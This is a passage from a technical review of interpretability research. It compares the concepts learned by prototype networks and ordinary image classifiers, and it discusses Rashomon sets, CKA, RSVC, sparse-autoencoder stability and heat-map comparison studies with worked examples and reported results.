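The colour rule and the shape rule both have a loss of 0, so both belong to the Rashomon set at any tolerance. The size rule gets one picture in four wrong and belongs only if $\epsilon$ is at least 0.25. One labelled red square would distinguish the colour rule from the shape rule, which no number of extra red circles and blue squares could do. The same problem arises with bird photographs, because the head stripe and wing bars of a species usually occur together.

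The class $\mathcal{F}$ has to include both network designs. If it contained only ordinary networks, a prototype network could not be a member, however accurate it was. Nobody can find the best possible neural network, so researchers measure the tolerance from a well-trained reference network or from the best network in a pool. TesNet and the ordinary network with the same ResNet-34 encoder differed in accuracy by half a percentage point on the bird photographs, so a tolerance of that size would include both.

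A task is underspecified when the data and the training procedure leave several such solutions open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, where they explored the problem in modern systems by retraining networks with different random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the starting weights. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which makes a decision hard to justify if it depends on which model someone happened to deploy.

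### What changes when only the randomness changes

Apicella and colleagues measured this variation by training pools of 100 networks. For pictures, they trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of animals and vehicles, and on Fashion-MNIST, which shows clothing. Within each pool, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training pictures, the pattern of dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training), or all three. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was at most half a percentage point.

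The individual answers varied much more. Ambiguity, the share of test pictures on which at least two networks in the Rashomon set disagree, reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. A picture counts even if only one of 100 networks differs from the rest, so an ambiguity of 50% does not mean that two typical networks disagree on half the pictures. If two networks each misclassify 14% of the pictures, they can disagree on at most 28%, since at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree.

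Apicella and colleagues also compared heat maps from pairs of networks that gave the same answer to the same picture. The most important pixels only partly overlapped. Accepting networks with a wider range of accuracies barely changed the overlap, so matching two networks more closely on accuracy would probably not make their explanations more alike. They do not treat different heat maps as proof of different mechanisms. Similar maps don't prove a shared concept either, since a heat map shows where the evidence lies but not what it is.

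Models that people can inspect directly vary too. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's next action from a description of the objects around it. They compared 100 models built from decision trees with 32 graph neural networks, which process objects and the relations between them. They used SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, to rank about 40 features for each model, then measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical).

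Agreement averaged 0.32 for the trees and 0.07 for the graph networks, rising to 0.40 and 0.14 on correct predictions. These scores cover the whole ranking, including features with so little influence that their order may be accidental. Agreement was better for the most influential features. Even so, an inspectable design did not determine which features a model learned to rely on, which weakens any assumption that prototypes reveal the only reasonable set of concepts for a task.

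Identical behaviour doesn't show that networks have learned the same concepts either. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained networks to choose actions step by step and used formal verification to find those that behaved identically in every situation they could reach. Gradient-based rankings of the input features still differed between some of these networks. Gradients measure the response to tiny changes in the input, but the inputs in this study were whole numbers, so the networks might differ only in how they would respond to inputs that never occur.

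### Equally accurate networks with different concepts

Concept bottleneck models allow a more direct test because each one computes its answer from named concepts. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for equally accurate models that used different concepts. They trained ten models together on one frozen vision transformer. Each model had its own small set of trainable adjustments to the transformer, its own concept predictors and its own classifier.

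Their training objective, with $M$ models, was to minimise

$$\max_m L_Y^{(m)} + \lambda \max_m L_C^{(m)} - \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} D^{(m)}.$$

$L_Y^{(m)}$ is model $m$'s loss on the class labels, and $L_C^{(m)}$ is its loss on the concept labels. Taking the maximum forces even the worst of the ten models to perform well. $D^{(m)}$ is 1 minus the average similarity between model $m$'s concept predictions and those of the other models, so the last term rewards differences in concept predictions. The constants $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between the terms. A model qualified for the Rashomon set if its combined error on classes and concepts was at most 0.03 higher than a reference model's, or roughly 1.5 percentage points for each.

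Feng and colleagues then listed the ten most influential concepts in each model and counted the different concepts across all the lists. Ten identical lists would give 10, and ten lists with nothing in common would give 100. They compared their method with ordinary retraining from different random seeds:

| Pictures | Trained to differ | Different seeds only |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 63 | 51 |
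| Animals (AwA2) | 59 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 61 | 36 |

The first column of counts shows that varied solutions exist, but not that they are common, because the training rewarded variety. The seeds-only column is better evidence about ordinary training, because those models were not rewarded for differing, yet their lists on birds still contained 51 different concepts. The counts include only models within the tolerance, so a method with fewer qualifying models had less chance of reaching a high count.

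One model in the search recognised beavers mostly by the absence of features such as stripes and a desert setting. Another relied on chewing teeth, small size and the absence of a desert. All the models learned from the same labelled list of concepts, so they differed in how they represented and used those concepts. A prototype network can vary more because it also learns what its concepts are. Its head alone can also vary, and a later method called Proto-RSet explores the alternatives.

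### One number for two embeddings

To compare networks without concept labels, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others introduced in 2019. Suppose both networks process the same $n$ photographs. The matrix $X$ holds one network's embeddings, with one row per photograph, and $Y$ holds the other's. The rows of $X$ and $Y$ can have different lengths. In the linear form that Feng and colleagues use,

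$$K = XX^\top, \qquad G = YY^\top, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\; HGH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HGH\rVert}.$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two photographs' embeddings in the first network, which measures how similar the embeddings are. $G$ is the same matrix for the second network. Multiplying by $H$ removes the averages. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices, and each norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if both networks have the same pattern of similarities, apart from scale, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

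CKA does not depend on how a network assigns features to units. The two earlier toy networks, one with units $h$ and $w$ and the other with units $h+w$ and $h-w$, have a CKA of 1 because changing the units only doubles every entry of $K$. This makes CKA useful for comparing networks whose units have no common order.

The same property makes a middling CKA score hard to interpret. For example, the eye stripe, wing bars and bill colour might vary independently and equally often in a set of photographs. A reference network represents the stripe and the bars with equal strength, a second network represents the stripe and the bill colour, and a third represents the bars and the bill colour. The second and third networks both have a CKA of 0.5 with the reference network, although the second lacks the bars and the third lacks the stripe.

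A high CKA score can also hide a missing concept. Suppose the reference network and the second network each represent their shared stripe three times as strongly as their other concept. CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, although each network has one concept that the other lacks. Either network's classification head could give its unshared concept a large weight, but this would not change CKA, which is calculated without the heads.

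### Comparing networks one concept at a time

Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC) gives each concept its own score. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) built it on CRAFT, which extracts concepts by factorising activations. For each class, they take the images that either network assigns to that class and cut each into 16 patches. They enlarge the patches, run them through both networks and extract ten concepts per class from each network. This shows how strongly each network's concepts appear in the same patches.

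The next step tests whether one network's activations can predict the other's concepts. Let $U_1$ hold the concept strengths from network 1 and $A_2$ the activations of network 2. RSVC looks for weights $W$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A_2 W - U_1\big)_i^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_1.$$

The penalty on $W$ favours predictions that use only a few units. RSVC then correlates the predicted strengths with the real ones on pictures not used to fit $W$. If network 1 has a concept for wing bars and the activations of network 2 predict its strength well, the correlation is close to 1. The procedure also runs in the other direction, because network 2 might contain all of network 1's concepts and more.

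A method that needs less computation compares the two extracted lists and keeps the best match for each concept. But one extraction might combine a dog's ears and snout into one concept while the other separates them. The best match would then be poor even if both networks represented both parts. Predicting from all the activations avoids much of this problem and usually gave higher scores. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore treat the best match as a noisy lower bound on similarity.

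RSVC was tested on two networks trained on bird photographs, some with an added pink square. For one network, the square appeared in 70% of the photographs of common eiders, a sea duck, so it helped to identify that species. For the other, it appeared in half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them. Both networks were about 34% accurate, but RSVC found the planted difference between them. The second network's activations predicted the first network's concepts for water and the eider's plumage well, but they hardly predicted its pink-square concept, with a correlation near 0.

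It also found differences that had not been planted. ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer were 79.8% and 81.3% accurate on ImageNet. Most of their concepts had medium or high similarity, but a few that mattered to one network were poorly represented in the other. For the barbell class, ResNet-50 had a concept that responded to hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from the transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people, which suggests that the transformer had no separate feature for the hands.

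A low correlation might come from pictures in which the concept hardly matters, so Kondapaneni and colleagues added a replacement test. They replaced the strengths of one concept in network 1 with strengths predicted from network 2's activations, rebuilt network 1's activations and passed them through its head. As a baseline, they repeated this with strengths predicted from network 1's own activations. Poor predictions changed the class scores when the concept was important but had little effect when it was not.

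This shows that network 1 uses the concept but does not test whether network 2 does. A low score for an important concept is good evidence of a difference, but a high score shows only that network 2 contains the information, which its classification head might ignore. In the earlier toy example, networks A and B both had units for the head pattern and the wing bars, so RSVC would rate these concepts as similar even though each network used only one of them.

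The scores also depend on the settings. Extracting 20 concepts per class instead of 10 raised the number of dissimilar concepts disproportionately. To study a prototype network with this method, a researcher could try to predict its prototype similarities from the opaque counterpart's activations, but the result would still need a baseline.

### One dictionary for several networks

RSVC extracts concepts separately and then looks for them in the other network. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, instead learn one list of concepts for several networks at once. Each network keeps its own encoder into the shared list and its own decoder back to its activations. At each training step, the method picks a network $i$ at random and encodes its activations $A^{(i)}$ into shared concept strengths:

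$$Z = \text{TopK}\big(W^{(i)}(A^{(i)} - b^{(i)})\big)$$

TopK keeps the $K$ highest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero. From the same $Z$, the decoders $D^{(j)}$ then have to reconstruct the activations of every network, including those that did not supply the input:

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\big\rVert$$

For example, if concept 12 is active when network 1 processes a photograph of a striped bird, it should also help rebuild the activations of networks 2 and 3 for that photograph. After training, a researcher can encode each network's activations for the photograph separately and check whether concept 12 is active every time.

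Thasarathan and colleagues applied this to the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, three image models trained in different ways. They found shared concepts ranging from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects. Concepts that all the models shared tended to be more important for reconstructing the activations. Some shared concepts had not appeared in autoencoders trained on one model alone, so a network may still have a concept that is missing from a list extracted from it separately.

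However, the loss favours shared concepts, because a concept that helps to reconstruct all the networks' activations lowers it more than one that helps with a single network. Thasarathan and colleagues still found features specific to DINOv2, but a universal dictionary is probably better at finding common concepts than at counting unshared ones. *SPARC* (2025) favours shared concepts more strongly by making all the networks activate the same dictionary entries for a given input, so any increase in overlap is partly a result of that rule.

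*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds the objection that these methods align concepts only by index number. Each network still has its own vector for concept 12, and the shared number does not guarantee a shared meaning. A researcher would need to inspect and change the concept in each network to find out whether both use it the same way.

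### Different concepts from the same network

A mismatch can arise even without a second network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model. In their main experiment, both autoencoders saw the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

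Autoencoder concepts have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the weights that detect the concepts and once using the weights that reconstruct the activations from them. A concept counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

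Autoencoders trained with different random seeds on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their roughly 33,000 concepts. On the larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 concepts shared 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts still appeared in only one autoencoder. Many of the unshared concepts had clear interpretations, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a person reading one list would have no reason to suspect that another run might omit them.

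Overlap fell as the number of concepts grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older penalty on concept strengths were more stable than those using TopK, which universal sparse autoencoders also use. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found overlaps above 90% with smaller autoencoders of the older type. The 30% figure therefore does not apply directly to a list of ten concepts from an image classifier, but it does show that the extractor alone can cause a large mismatch.

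Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that simply counting mismatched concepts overstates how serious the mismatch is. They estimated how likely each concept was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable concepts carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and lay in regions of the embedding that recurred between runs. Autoencoders trained from different seeds often seem to divide the same region along different axes, much as $h+w$ and $h-w$ describe the same two marks as $h$ and $w$.

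Counting every unmatched concept equally would therefore exaggerate the difference between two networks. Weighting concepts by their effect on the class scores would reduce the problem, as would testing whether a group of concepts in one network can predict a group in the other.

### The control that a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher extracts concepts from a prototype network and its opaque counterpart, finds the best match for each, and averages the results. An average of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, looks like evidence that the prototype layer changed the concepts. The researcher then trains a second opaque counterpart from another seed and extracts its concepts in the same way. Finally, a repeat extraction from the first counterpart shows how much the extractor itself varies. These are invented results:

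| Pair | Average best match | Shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two extractions from one counterpart | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Two counterparts with different seeds | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Prototype network and counterpart | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Two ordinary networks also differ from each other, which accounts for 0.40 of the 0.45 shortfall. The prototype network adds only 0.05, so on this measure architecture explains at most a small part of the mismatch. Even that 0.05 could be chance, because if three ordinary counterparts gave pairwise matches of 0.54, 0.60 and 0.66, a result of 0.55 would fall within their normal range. The researcher should also compare prototype networks trained from different seeds, since their concepts may vary more or less than those of ordinary networks.

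Kondapaneni and colleagues provide an example of such a control, though without prototype networks. They took vision transformers pretrained by two methods, DINO and MAE, and fine-tuned them on bird photographs, where both reached about 71% accuracy. The average concept similarity between the DINO and MAE networks was 0.80, and it was the same with another seed. Between two DINO networks that differed only in the seed, it was 0.89. The pretraining method therefore made a difference, but more than half of the shortfall from 1 also appeared between the two DINO networks. Some of that shortfall comes from RSVC itself, which cannot perfectly predict even a network's own concepts.

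The two DINO networks also started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could affect only the later training. Whether this is the right control depends on the comparison. If a prototype network and its counterpart start from the same ImageNet weights, the second counterpart should start from them too. Different starting weights would set the baseline too low, and a real effect of the prototype layer could then look like ordinary variation.

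Starting weights and training data can change concepts substantially. In experiments on birds, Kondapaneni and colleagues found that adding photographs of cars to the training data made a ResNet-18 network's concepts clearly less similar to those of the original. Pretraining on ImageNet produced the largest difference. Leaving out 169 classes of waterbirds changed the concepts only slightly, although accuracy on the full set of birds fell from 34% to 25%. Comparing two networks' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether their concepts are similar. A fair comparison has to match the starting weights, the photographs and their cropping as well as the accuracy.

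An average can still hide a consistent effect of the architecture. Suppose every opaque counterpart has a concept for the yellow plumage that prothonotary and Wilson's warblers share, and no ProtoPNet has it because the separation term discourages shared features. One missing concept among hundreds would barely change the average match. Changing the seed may also remove concepts, but they may differ from run to run, whereas the prototype layer would remove the same one every time. Finding such an effect requires training several networks of each design and recording which concepts recur in each group.

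## What direct comparisons have found

Nobody appears to have published that full experiment. Several studies compare a prototype network with an ordinary one that has the same type of encoder, looking at accuracy, heat maps or the positions of prototypes in the embedding. Each study omits at least one of the controls, usually the second ordinary network trained from a different seed.

### Four self-explaining models beside a ResNet-34

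Gautam and colleagues made the widest of these comparisons to test KMEx (K-Means Explainer), their nearest-prototype method for a frozen encoder. The encoder was a trained ResNet-34, which averages its grid into one vector of 512 numbers per picture. KMEx finds prototypes for each class by running k-means clustering on the vectors of that class's training pictures. The clustering starts with a few centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats until the centres settle.

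For example, suppose four photographs of clay-colored sparrows have the vectors (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 4). With two prototypes per species, k-means puts the prototypes at (3, 0) and (0, 3). If Brewer's sparrow has a prototype at (3, 3), a new photograph at (3, 1) has a squared distance of 1 from the nearest clay-colored prototype and 4 from the Brewer's prototype, so KMEx classifies it as a clay-colored sparrow. The rule works well if ordinary training has already moved the classes into separate regions.

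Gautam and colleagues compared KMEx with three models that need their own training: ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE. They averaged ProtoPNet's feature grid so that each prototype represented a whole image rather than a part. FLINT adds a second network that learns a dictionary of attributes. ProtoVAE learns to reconstruct the image from its embedding, so it can also turn its prototypes into images. All the models used a ResNet-34 encoder, except that ProtoVAE used a different one on four of the seven image datasets.

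To compare explanations, they applied layer-wise relevance propagation to 100 test pictures from each set. They dropped the signs in each heat map and rescaled it so that its values added up to 1. If $m(q)$ is the share of relevance at pixel $q$ in a self-explaining model's map and $m_0(q)$ is the share in the ordinary network's map, the divergence between them is

$$D = \sum_q m(q)\,\log\frac{m(q)}{m_0(q)}.$$

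The divergence between identical maps is 0. Suppose a picture has only two regions, a head and a wing, and one map divides the relevance equally between them. Its divergence from a map that gives the head 0.9 and the wing 0.1 is 0.51. If the second map instead gives the head 0.99 and the wing 0.01, the divergence rises to 1.61. Regions that the ordinary network's map leaves almost blank can therefore dominate the result.

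These are the results for KMEx and ProtoPNet, with accuracies averaged over five runs:

| Pictures | ResNet-34 accuracy | KMEx accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | KMEx divergence | ProtoPNet divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.130 | 0.749 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 0.105 | 1.071 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.6% | 92.4% | 94.4% | 0.115 | 0.906 |
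| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 84.9% | 0.117 | 0.896 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 91.8% | 91.9% | 88.1% | 0.461 | 2.598 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 0.088 | 0.898 |
| CelebA (male or female) | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 0.717 | 4.785 |

On every dataset, ProtoPNet's heat maps diverged from the ordinary network's about six to ten times as much as KMEx's did. This was true even on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where ProtoPNet was exactly as accurate as the ordinary network. KMEx keeps the ordinary network's encoder, so its divergence comes only from the new head. Divergence is hard to compare across datasets because STL-10 and CelebA, where both models diverged most, have larger images.

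This is the best direct evidence that equally accurate networks of the two kinds can give different explanations, but Gautam and colleagues do not report a baseline for how much two ordinary ResNet-34s trained from different seeds diverge. In other studies, the heat maps of retrained networks overlapped only partly, so some of ProtoPNet's divergence would probably appear without prototypes.

ProtoVAE's results are another reason for caution. Its divergence was 0.656 on MNIST, 0.667 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.431 on SVHN and 0.605 on CIFAR-10, lower than ProtoPNet's on all four. These are the four datasets on which ProtoVAE did not use a ResNet-34 encoder. If divergence measured how far a model's features had moved from the ordinary network's, ProtoPNet should probably have been closer, because it has the same encoder design as that network. The measure may also respond to how smooth or scattered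 a map is.

The heat maps come closer to measuring shared use than to measuring the other two senses of sameness, because they estimate which pixels affected the answer. They don't identify which property of those pixels mattered. Dropping the signs also makes evidence for a class look the same as evidence against it.

### Unused prototypes and missing attributes

Gautam and colleagues call a prototype "ghosted" if it is never the closest match for any training picture. In ProtoPNet, 61% of the 50 prototypes for MNIST were ghosted, as were 70% of the 40 for CelebA. ProtoVAE had no ghosted prototypes on MNIST but 64% on STL-10, and FLINT had 22% on CelebA. KMEx had none on any dataset, as expected, because each k-means centre is the average of the pictures assigned to it.

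The KMEx paper describes ghosted prototypes as never used for prediction. This is true of KMEx, which predicts from the nearest prototype alone. But ProtoPNet adds up the weighted similarities to all its prototypes, so one that is never the nearest can still change the score. For ProtoPNet, the ghosting figure shows that many prototypes are redundant or badly placed, but a researcher would have to remove them to find out whether the network relies on them.

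The diversity score measures how close a model's prototypes are to one another, using the model's own measure of similarity. A score near 0 means the prototypes are well separated, and a score near 1 means they are almost interchangeable. On CelebA, ProtoVAE scored 0.014, KMEx 0.026, ProtoPNet 0.715 and FLINT 0.948.

These scores depend on the scale of the embedding. If similarity is measured as negative distance, two prototypes at a distance of 1 have a score of 0.84. Multiplying every number in the embedding by 10 lowers the score below 0.001 without changing which prototype is nearest to each picture. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned a wider range of concepts.

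A further experiment gives more evidence about what the prototypes represent, because it used CelebA, in which people have labelled each face for 40 attributes. Gautam and colleagues represented each prototype by the nearest training picture and counted the attributes that appeared in at least one of those pictures. ProtoPNet's prototypes covered no more than 32 attributes, even when the network was trained with more than 12 prototypes. When the researchers kept ProtoPNet's encoder but replaced its prototypes with k-means centres, the number of attributes covered kept rising as they added centres.

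The limit of 32 therefore came from where ProtoPNet had placed its prototypes, not from its encoder alone. Someone who compared only the displayed prototypes with an ordinary network's concepts could wrongly conclude that ProtoPNet lacked an attribute its embedding contained. The evidence is indirect, because the nearest picture may happen to show a person with glasses even if the prototype has nothing to do with glasses. Probing both encoders for each attribute would test more directly what information they share.

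From these results, Gautam and colleagues conclude that the designs of other self-explaining models lead to "drastically different learned representation spaces and local explanations". The divergence scores support the claim about explanations, though they lack a baseline. The claim about representation spaces may be right, but the experiments don't establish it, because they don't match directions between networks or include a measure that compares two embeddings directly, such as CKA.

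### An ordinary classifier as a prototype model

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, start from the opposite direction and prove that an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) already has the form of a prototype model. Their theorem covers networks that average the grid and then apply a linear head. Averaging first and then multiplying by the class vector $v$ gives the same result as multiplying first and then averaging:

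$$\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} x_r\right)\cdot v = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(x_r\cdot v\right)$$

$R$ is the number of cells. Suppose a grid has two cells, (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the class vector is (2, −1). The average cell is (2, 1), which gives a score of 3. The separate cells score 5 and 1, which also average to 3. The right-hand side compares each cell with a stored vector and combines the results by a simple rule, as a prototype model does. The class vector is the prototype, the dot product is the similarity, and each class has one prototype.

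The theorem is correct but depends on a broad definition of a prototype, and Boubekki and Clemmensen themselves find class vectors unsatisfactory as prototypes. Training places $v$ so that a class falls on the right side of a boundary, and $v$ may be far from every image of the class. Giving each class several vectors didn't help in their preliminary experiments, because one direction came to dominate.

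They measured the problem with cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors at right angles. For each model, they averaged the cosine between a class's vectors or prototypes and the embeddings of pictures from that class ("within"), and then did the same with all other pictures ("outside"):

| Model | MNIST within / outside | STL-10 within / outside | Birds within / outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 0.48 / −0.05 | 0.46 / −0.04 | 0.51 / 0.00 |
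| KMEx, one prototype per class | 0.88 / 0.32 | 0.79 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.47 |
| ProtoPNet | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

On MNIST, all three models were 99.4% accurate, but the values were 0.48 and −0.05 for the CNN and 1.00 and 1.00 for ProtoPNet. Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute this difference to the distinct geometry that prototype training produces. The difference does not show that the two networks use different concepts.

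One reason is that Chen and colleagues end ProtoPNet's encoder with a sigmoid, so every number in a feature vector lies between 0 and 1. Two such vectors can't point in opposite directions, and they can be nearly at right angles only if each is close to zero wherever the other is large. Two long, unrelated vectors of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have an average cosine of about 0.75. If the numbers fall only between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is about 0.99.

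The toy sparrow networks show that this can matter very little. If the first number represents the head pattern and the second the wing bars, a bird with only the head pattern is at (1, 0) and a bird with only the wing bars is at (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. Dividing every number by 10 and then adding 0.5 moves the birds to (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and raises their cosine to 0.98. Every distance shrinks by the same factor, so each bird's nearest prototype stays the same. The network still has the same two concepts, and the two embeddings would count as identical under CKA, which ignores averages and overall scale.

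The table also compares different kinds of vector. A CNN's class vector can contain negative numbers, whereas a KMEx prototype is a cluster centre, the average of a group of embeddings, which are never negative in a ResNet-34. KMEx uses the same frozen encoder as the CNN, yet replacing the class vectors with cluster centres raised the cosines on MNIST from 0.48 and −0.05 to 0.88 and 0.32. If the choice of vector can change the cosines this much within one embedding, similar differences between two networks don't show whether their concepts differ.

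Boubekki and Clemmensen also mapped the embeddings of the twenty sparrow species in the bird dataset in two dimensions. The CNN's class vectors were scattered and rarely near their own species, while the KMEx prototypes lay inside the clusters. This supports their advice to use cluster centres as prototypes. But the map and the cosines each compare vectors with data within a single network, so they do not test whether different networks contain the same information, have matching directions or use the information in the same way.

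In another experiment, they kept the individual cells. They clustered the cell vectors of each class from the frozen encoder, assigned every cell in a new picture to its nearest cluster centre, and chose the class with the most cells. This reached 75.2% accuracy on birds, compared with 79.1% for the CNN, so ordinary training had left much of the information about species in individual cells. Those cells do not necessarily represent bird parts, since each has a large receptive field. When Gautam and colleagues tried a similar method, some of the prototypes showed background.

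### Why ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds ranges from 66% to 79%

In Boubekki and Clemmensen's comparison on birds, ProtoPNet was much less accurate (66.4%) than the CNN (79.1%) and KMEx (78.6%). Chen and colleagues had reported 79.2% for ProtoPNet with the same ResNet-34 encoder, and Hoffmann and colleagues reproduced this result with 79.6%.

Cropping probably explains a large part of the gap between 79.2% and 66.4%. Chen and colleagues used cropped photographs, in which the bird is larger and most of the background is gone. Boubekki and Clemmensen do not mention cropping. For uncropped photographs, *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) lists 72.4% for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34 and 76.0% for the ordinary network. If Boubekki and Clemmensen used uncropped photographs, cropping would account for about 7 of the 13 points.

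Training could account for the rest. ProtoPNet's original training procedure includes making altered copies of the photographs in advance, which makes the training set 30 times as large, according to Davoodi and colleagues. Boubekki and Clemmensen followed the procedure of Gautam and colleagues, who used the same learning rates and loss weights for ProtoPNet on all seven of their datasets. On birds, the resulting ProtoPNet classified 99.4% of the training photographs correctly but generalised poorly to new ones, so more varied training photographs might have helped.

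On STL-10, the problem was instead that ProtoPNet did poorly even on the training pictures, reaching only 74.2% on them and 72.7% on the test pictures. Gautam and colleagues' whole-picture version had reached 88.1% on the same test. A poorly trained prototype network may lack concepts that a better-trained one would learn, so its differences from an ordinary network can't be attributed to the prototype layer.

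ProtoPNet is sensitive to such choices. Willard and colleagues searched for good training settings with six encoders, using the equivalent of 12 days on one graphics processor for each variant of the model. They found that ProtoPNet matched or beat much more elaborate designs once they replaced distance with cosine similarity and tuned the settings. This sensitivity also limits what the table of cosines can show about prototype networks in general. A ProtoPNet that measures similarity by cosine has to separate the species by direction, so its embedding would probably look quite different.

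ProtoPNet does not always reach 79% accuracy on cropped photographs either. In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme and colleagues trained it on cropped birds and obtained 72.5% with ResNet-50 and 75.1% with VGG-19. Hoffmann and colleagues got 76.4% with a plain VGG-19 and 79.2% with a version that includes batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network during training. Carmichael and colleagues also found that the original ProtoPNet code lets accuracy on the test photographs influence training, which can make the published figures too high.

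Even networks with similar accuracy may therefore have been trained differently. Tan and colleagues, whose extracted parts scored well on consistency, altered the training images for their ordinary bird classifiers only by mirroring them, whereas many prototype networks use the 30-fold enlarged training set.

### Heat maps of tumour tissue

Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, came closer to accuracy parity. They trained an ordinary CNN and a ProtoPNet with each of three encoders to detect cancer in microscope pictures of lymph nodes. They tuned the settings of every network, and the accuracies within each pair differed by less than one percentage point:

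| Encoder | CNN accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | Same answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 97.5% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.3% | 95.5% | 95.4% |

With DenseNet-121, the CNN misclassified 2.5% of the pictures and ProtoPNet misclassified 1.9%, so the two had to agree on at least 95.6%. Their accuracies alone therefore explain the high agreement, which Amorim and colleagues take as a sign that the predictions are related.

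The figures imply that the networks shared some errors. Since there are only two possible answers, both must have been wrong on about 0.9% of the pictures, roughly half of ProtoPNet's errors. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 0.05%. However, some pictures may be hard for any network, and two networks can make the same mistake for different reasons.

Amorim and colleagues mainly aimed to rank eight methods for drawing heat maps. They used each method to draw maps from the CNN and compared these with ProtoPNet's maps for four prototypes, using ten measures of overlap. For each measure, they ranked the methods from 1 (most overlap) to 8 (least). With DenseNet-121, SmoothGrad had average ranks between 2.2 and 3.1, depending on the prototype, and an older method called Deconvolution had 6.2. With ResNet-152, the order was less clear, and Deconvolution (3.6)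 ranked ahead of SmoothGrad (5.0) for one prototype.

The experiment uses ProtoPNet's maps as the ground truth for post-hoc maps of a CNN because ProtoPNet is self-explaining. But the CNN has different weights, so if its map highlights a different group of cells from ProtoPNet's, the post-hoc method may have failed, or the two networks may rely on different tissue. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes that both networks should rely on the same tissue.

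The ranks also don't show how much the maps overlap, since even the best-ranked of the eight methods could produce maps that overlap poorly with ProtoPNet's. Amorim and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad and Occlusion did well partly because ProtoPNet's enlarged maps are smooth. Occlusion covers regions of a picture and records how the CNN's confidence changes, so it tests what the CNN uses. The study has no similar test for ProtoPNet and compares only locations, so it is weak evidence about whether the two networks use the same features.

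A separate test on breast tissue gives further reason to doubt ProtoPNet as a standard for judging heat maps. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* reports that a ProtoPNet with about 85% accuracy had ten prototypes per class, but only two in each class were distinct, and those for malignant tissue showed medically irrelevant regions. If the tumour network had similar prototypes, a heat map that correctly described the CNN could score badly because it disagreed with them.

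### Closer matching and what it leaves untested

Newer comparisons keep more conditions the same across models but measure even less about individual concepts. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares several concept-based models, including ProtoPNet, with ordinary networks on seven image datasets, with three seeds each. All the models use a ResNet-18 encoder. The paper reports accuracy and, for the concept-based models, how much information the concepts carry about the image and about its label.

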